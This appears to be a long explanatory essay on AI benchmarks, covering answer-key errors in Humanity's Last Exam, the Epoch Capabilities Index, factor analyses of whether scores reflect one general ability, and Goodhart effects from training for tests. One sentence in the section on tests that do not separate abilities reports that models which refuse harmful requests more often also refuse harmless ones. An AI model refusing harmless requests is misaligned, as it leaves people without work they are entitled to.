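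Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from early 2025, is a harder test with about 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, some of them with images. Its organizers tried each proposed question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. This partly explains the low initial scores, such as 3.1% for GPT-4o and 8.8% for o1.

This filter also lets wrong answer keys through. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It removes none of the 50 bad ones, because a model that gives the true answer appears to fail. The share of bad questions rises from 5% to 21%. Expert reviewers can catch some of the bad questions, but only if they have time to check each answer properly. GPQA's filter tends to remove questions with wrong keys, because a question is left out of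 Diamond when specialists reach a different answer from the key.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth as of 2002, and the answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. HLE's organizers then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The two reviews covered slightly different questions and used different standards, and some of the dispute is about what counts as wrong when published findings conflict. Both rates are several times the highest error rate consistent with the top scores on Diamond.

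HLE's organizers speculated that models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best score that year was 38.3%, according to Stanford HAI. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the tracker AI Stats, but that model could use tools, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Scores on HLE have more room to rise than scores on GPQA, though some HLE questions have incorrect official answers, so a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

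### Closed questions and scientific work

GPQA and HLE both consist of self-contained questions with known answers that are quick to grade. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the standard benchmark recipe as a text-only task with an easily graded answer that experts can finish within several hours. The essay calls this recipe obsolete and GPQA "clearly saturated".

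Scientists spend much of their time on work that doesn't fit this recipe, such as choosing a question, noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, and deciding when to give up on an idea. R&D World describes a preprint that gave AI agents six days and $3,000 each to do research on their own. The agents reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers competently. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' feedback, and their papers were rated "reject" or "strong reject". Many human papers are rejected too, so the reasons matter more than the verdicts. The agents' weaknesses were in judgment, which a four-option question does not test.

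GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on Diamond but settled only 2 of the 68 open conjectures in the FrontierMath Erdős test. Those conjectures are in mathematics, not natural science, and are far harder than anything in GPQA, because no human had solved them. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model is worse at open problems than a typical PhD, who would probably have settled none. It does show that a model can score almost perfectly on Diamond and still fail at most research problems.

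Epoch AI suggests judging research done by AI systems the way people judge each other's, for instance by whether a system can win a best-paper award at a conference. The International Mathematical Olympiad took this approach in 2025, when its official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. The drawback is that experts must spend hours on every result.

GPQA is text-only, so it doesn't test vision, which a chemist who reads spectra or a biologist who looks through a microscope depends on all day. Epoch AI's researchers tested models' vision with an everyday task. At a staff retreat, they laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and gave several models the manual. The models had to name the step in which each part first appears. The question has one right answer, and the researchers think a person could do it in well under half an hour, but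 the best models got around 40%.

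## Whether scores on many tests show one general ability

A model that beats another in science usually beats it in mathematics and programming too. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, so a shared subject makes only a modest difference. The best models' abilities are still uneven. They correctly answer nearly every GPQA question but fewer than half of the questions about a furniture manual.

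When scores correlate this strongly, one number can summarize most of them. An example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compares to an IQ test. A high ECI could mean that a model has one general ability, or only that its developer worked on many separate abilities.

### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method. It places each model's capability C and each benchmark's difficulty D on the same scale, and predicts the model's score as

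1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The log-odds of the score are α(C − D), so each extra point of capability adds α to the log-odds.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an index of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On WeirdML, α(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6, or 0.37, for a score of 59%. On ARC-AGI it is 0.97, for a score of 72%. A model with an index of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. The same ten-point increase in capability therefore raises the score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a sudden jump on a single benchmark may mean only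 that its slope is steep.

A program looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores, without using the models' release dates, size or training computation. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common.

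Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. On the easy one, an old model scores 50% and a middling model 90%. The log-odds of these scores are 0 and 2.2, and dividing the difference by the slope puts the middling model 22 points ahead. On the hard test, the middling model scores 20% and a new model 80%. Their log-odds are −1.4 and 1.4, which puts the new model 28 points ahead of the middling one. The new model is therefore 50 points above the old model, though the two never took the same test. On the easy test, the new model and any better one would score over 99%, so that test alone could not measure how far ahead the new model was.

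The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. In theory a ten-point gain means the same anywhere on the scale, but that equality comes from the formula and nobody has measured it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this makes general capability hard to plot, and compares it to IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as one from 85 to 100. Epoch AI also points out that the index reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems, not for people.

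On the scale Ho and colleagues used, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023, GPT-4o scored 1.77 in May 2024, and o1 at high reasoning effort scored 2.28 by the end of 2024. They estimate that the leading models' rate of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is only moderate evidence of an acceleration, because their method also detected one 38% of the time, on average, in simulations that had none. But SWE-bench was one of 38 benchmarks, so its new test set and scaffolds could not have produced the change by themselves.

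Ho and colleagues also checked whether their capability index predicts METR's time horizons. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithms of the time horizons. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average for every model. Combining tests evidently improves prediction. But METR's tasks are also well-defined problems with a clear pass mark, so this result shows that the index predicts scores on other tests and is weaker evidence that it predicts performance on ordinary work.

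### How much one factor explains

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this by a single "general intelligence", or g. Researchers now look for such a factor with methods like principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between test-takers. If k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the share that this first component captures is

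(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

A single component can explain at most 20% of the variance in standardized scores on five unrelated tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.71, it can explain (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5, or 77%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the share is typically 40–60% for people.

Burnell and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to 29 language models in 2023, and Ilić and Gignac applied it to 591 in 2024. Later studies include *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and a study by Krakauer.

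| Study | Models | Tests | Share captured by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of what all its factors capture |
| Epoch AI | – | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

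The methods and samples differ too much to compare the figures closely. Epoch AI's figure is the lowest, probably because its tests are more varied and include games, video and office work. Krakauer's is the highest and comes from the fewest models and tests.

Epoch AI also examined the second component, which was barely larger than one would expect in random data. It gave positive weights to tests of agents that use a computer or do office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this component all came from Anthropic, and the five lowest from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues found something similar in the errors of their statistical model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test with images.

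Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the five tests then turned negative, which Krakauer interprets as specialization hidden beneath the general factor. But the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. All five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, and a surplus on one test requires a deficit elsewhere. With five tests, this forces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA, and the school problems of GSM8K with the short programs of HumanEval. This suggests a difference between long reasoning and routine execution, though 19 models are too few to establish one.

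### Why the scores might agree

Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two tests will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. To allow for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Release dates therefore explain part of the agreement between tests, but among models of similar age, those that scored well on one test still tended to score well on the others.

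Model size is another possible explanation for the general factor. *Quantifying construct validity* argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, and size did account for 47% of the factor's variation. When the analysis included size explicitly, the dominant factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. But the thesis also converted the scores to log-odds, and that change alone gave factors with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion seems to have caused the split, so the split doesn't show that the general factor was only an effect of size. A link with size wouldn't rule out a general ability either, since larger models may score better because they have more of it.

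Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A developer that gathers more of this text, or filters it better, trains its model on more mathematics, code and biology at once.

Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them and developers can afford the work. Similarly, hotels with good beds tend to have good breakfasts because owners with large budgets spend money on both, even though better beds don't improve the breakfast. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent possibility, since Anthropic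 concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

Psychologists have debated for a century whether people's test scores reflect one general ability. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. Nearly every AI benchmark requires a model to read English, follow instructions and keep track of several facts, so scores on different benchmarks would correlate somewhat even without a general ability.

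Factor analysis also depends on differences between models, so it could not detect a general ability that every model had to the same degree. The strength of the factor therefore doesn't measure how close AI is to human-level generality. In Krakauer's data, the first component was strongest among models from March 2023 to March 2024, at 92%, and fell to 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, even though the later models were far more capable. The 64% comes from only four models, so the fall is uncertain. Psychologists use "general" to mean that abilities go together, while in debates about artificial general intelligence it usually means that a system can do most of what people can. A group of models could have a very strong common factor even if all of them were bad at most things.

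### Tests that do not separate abilities

Psychologists expect tests of the same ability to correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this holds for AI, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Tests of "reasoning" correlated with tests of "knowledge" about as well as with each other. One ability score per model also predicted answers to individual questions on both kinds of test almost as well as two separate scores did. Either the two abilities go together in language models, or the tests measure a mix of both. Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor (what all the tests have in common) before comparing, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

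Desai and colleagues estimated the effects of scoring format and concept label together, and found that sharing a format raised the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as much as sharing a concept did. Tests with free-form answers judged by a language model formed a separate group. Part of any common factor may therefore be skill at a common type of test, and most tests in the index have answers that a program can mark.

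Scores on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of prejudice or because of poor reasoning.

Tests of behaviour don't fit the general pattern, and the general factor doesn't include good judgment about when to refuse requests. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones, so models that do well on one kind of test tend to do poorly on the other.

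### The review of 445 benchmarks

An index can be no broader than the tests in it, and the review by Bean and colleagues shows that many tests relate only loosely to what they are meant to measure. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most from 2018 to 2024, and searched the titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189 papers. A language model narrowed these to 522, and the 29 experts kept 445. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed list of questions about the ability being tested, the tasks, the scoring and the authors' claims. A second expert repeated this for 46 papers and agreed only moderately with the first, so the review's percentages are approximate.

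About a fifth of the papers did not define the ability they tested. Researchers dispute 47.8% of the definitions the other papers gave, such as those of "harmlessness". Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Four fifths relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with a key, and 40.7% used nothing else.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K as an example.

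| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear, but it does not separate reading from logic |
| Measure only that ability | Arithmetic slips also cost marks; the designers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the test |
| Choose representative tasks | Varied problems that people checked, but no rewordings |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a concern, because the problems were new |
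| Prepare for contamination | No private problems in reserve |
| Compare models statistically | Large sample, with repeated runs |
| Analyse the errors | Missing |
| Justify the claim | Explains its advantages over older sets, but not how school mathematics relates to reasoning in general |

They judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, and object only when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Many disputes about benchmarks similarly arise when people use a test that is adequate for a narrow claim to support a wider one. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review and gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight, so it describes research practice better than it describes the scores in company announcements.

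### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down when governments relied on them for control. Marilyn Strathern later expressed this idea, known as Goodhart's law, more generally, saying that a measure no longer measures well once people aim at it. The law covers several mechanisms, some more damaging than others.

Selection inflates scores when a developer tries many versions of a model and publishes the best score, which is partly due to luck. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite a study that found some companies had privately tested many variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, and released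 only the best variant's result.

A measure can also work over most of its range but fail near the top. A model can go from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified mostly by fixing more bugs, but to go from 90% to 97% it has to pass tests that reject correct fixes.

The most important mechanism for the 2024 scores is causal, because practice on a test's format raises scores just as better ability does. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such practice explained the lead of newer models on multiple-choice questions. It usually teaches something useful as well, so scores still track ability, but less closely. Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is too strong here. Developers had made contest mathematics a target by 2024, and the gains still carried over to contests held after the models came out.

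The index partly protects against training for benchmarks, because a model trained for one benchmark will score higher on it than its other scores predict. But if a developer trains for all of them, every score rises along with the index, and the scores don't reveal the cause. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index may overestimate some models for this reason. It mentions evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively, so the gap between these models and the leading closed ones may be larger than the index suggests.

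### Whether the audits undo the case for general capability

Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines will never have general intelligence. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, which mathematics can describe only in part. Machine learning assumes that the future will resemble the training data, and in such systems it often doesn't. They illustrate the problem with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses one ends up with 1.5 × 0.6, or 90%, of the original sum, a loss of about 5% a round. The average over many cases is therefore a poor guide to what happens in any one case. A benchmark is a fixed sample of tasks, so a high score on it can't show how a system would perform when conditions change.

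They use OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified to argue that the scores are weak evidence of general ability in any case. But they write that it would be a mistake to treat a benchmark's failure as support for their own thesis, because a faulty test does not show that the ability it was meant to measure is absent.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument about SWE-bench Pro is weaker. They attribute the fall from over 70% to 23% to the move to private commercial code, though they acknowledge that Pro's tasks are harder. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Li and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation in *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering*, saying the fall "strongly indicates memorization". But the 23% is a score on Pro's public set, and tight limits on each attempt account for part of the fall.

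They also predict that tests with truly new material will show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training data. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude the following month is strong evidence against this, because no training data contained such a proof. They could reply that mathematics is a closed formal system, and that their argument concerns open-ended settings such as conversation. That would save their main thesis, but they would have to give up the prediction as they wrote it.

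People who trust the common trend can accept every one of the audits. Their argument is that each test has its own faults, which should partly cancel when one combines many tests. *Quantifying construct validity* appeals to the law of large numbers in this way. How well it works depends on whether the faults are independent. If each test misjudges a model by a typical error s, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of ρ, the average of k tests has a typical error of

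s · √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k )

If 39 tests each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 1.6 points. Even a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raises this to 5.6 points, and adding more tests cannot reduce it below 5.5. Wrong answer keys are mostly independent from one test to the next, but training aimed at benchmarks in general and the restriction to tasks that a program can mark affect nearly all tests.

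Shared errors of this size could easily mislead someone comparing two models with similar indices. They explain the trend much less convincingly, because an error that raises all scores equally doesn't change the trend. The error would have to keep growing to create a false one. It has probably grown somewhat, given how much developers now spend on training for checkable tasks. But results from new contests, open problems and software work also improved, though unevenly.

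The evidence therefore supports a real common trend across the tasks that benchmarks cover, but gives much less support to the claim that a single ability inside the models produces it. Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor but preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they saw little sign that the models could handle new kinds of problem.

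### Evidence that could decide

Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated test of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders haven't seen the models' training data, so they don't know what is unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models fail also attract the most attention, which biases the sample. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced one candidate, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience. AI systems struggled with it, but low scores alone don't show whether there is one general ability, because a very hard test can still measure that ability. The relevant evidence is whether the models with the highest index learn the game fastest.

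Experiments on a single model would be more direct. Researchers could train each copy of a base model on a different subject and measure how much its scores in the other subjects improve. If there is one underlying ability, scores should rise in all subjects. When Wei and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs, its mathematics scores rose only slightly once the grading was fair. That looks more like separate abilities, but it was one model and one kind of training. *Quantifying construct validity* suggests intervening on the circuits inside a model that are linked to a capability. If disabling one circuit lowered scores on many unrelated tests but left basic language intact, that would be evidence of a shared ability, of a kind that comparisons between models cannot provide.

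Landgrebe and Smith's thesis needs a different test, because it concerns whether a system stays reliable while its surroundings keep changing. Researchers could put agents to work in several organizations for a year without retraining them, and have people judge the results. The same trial could test the index if the researchers recorded in advance which models it predicted would do best. The index would have to predict success better than release dates do, since almost anything that rises over time will seem to predict progress.
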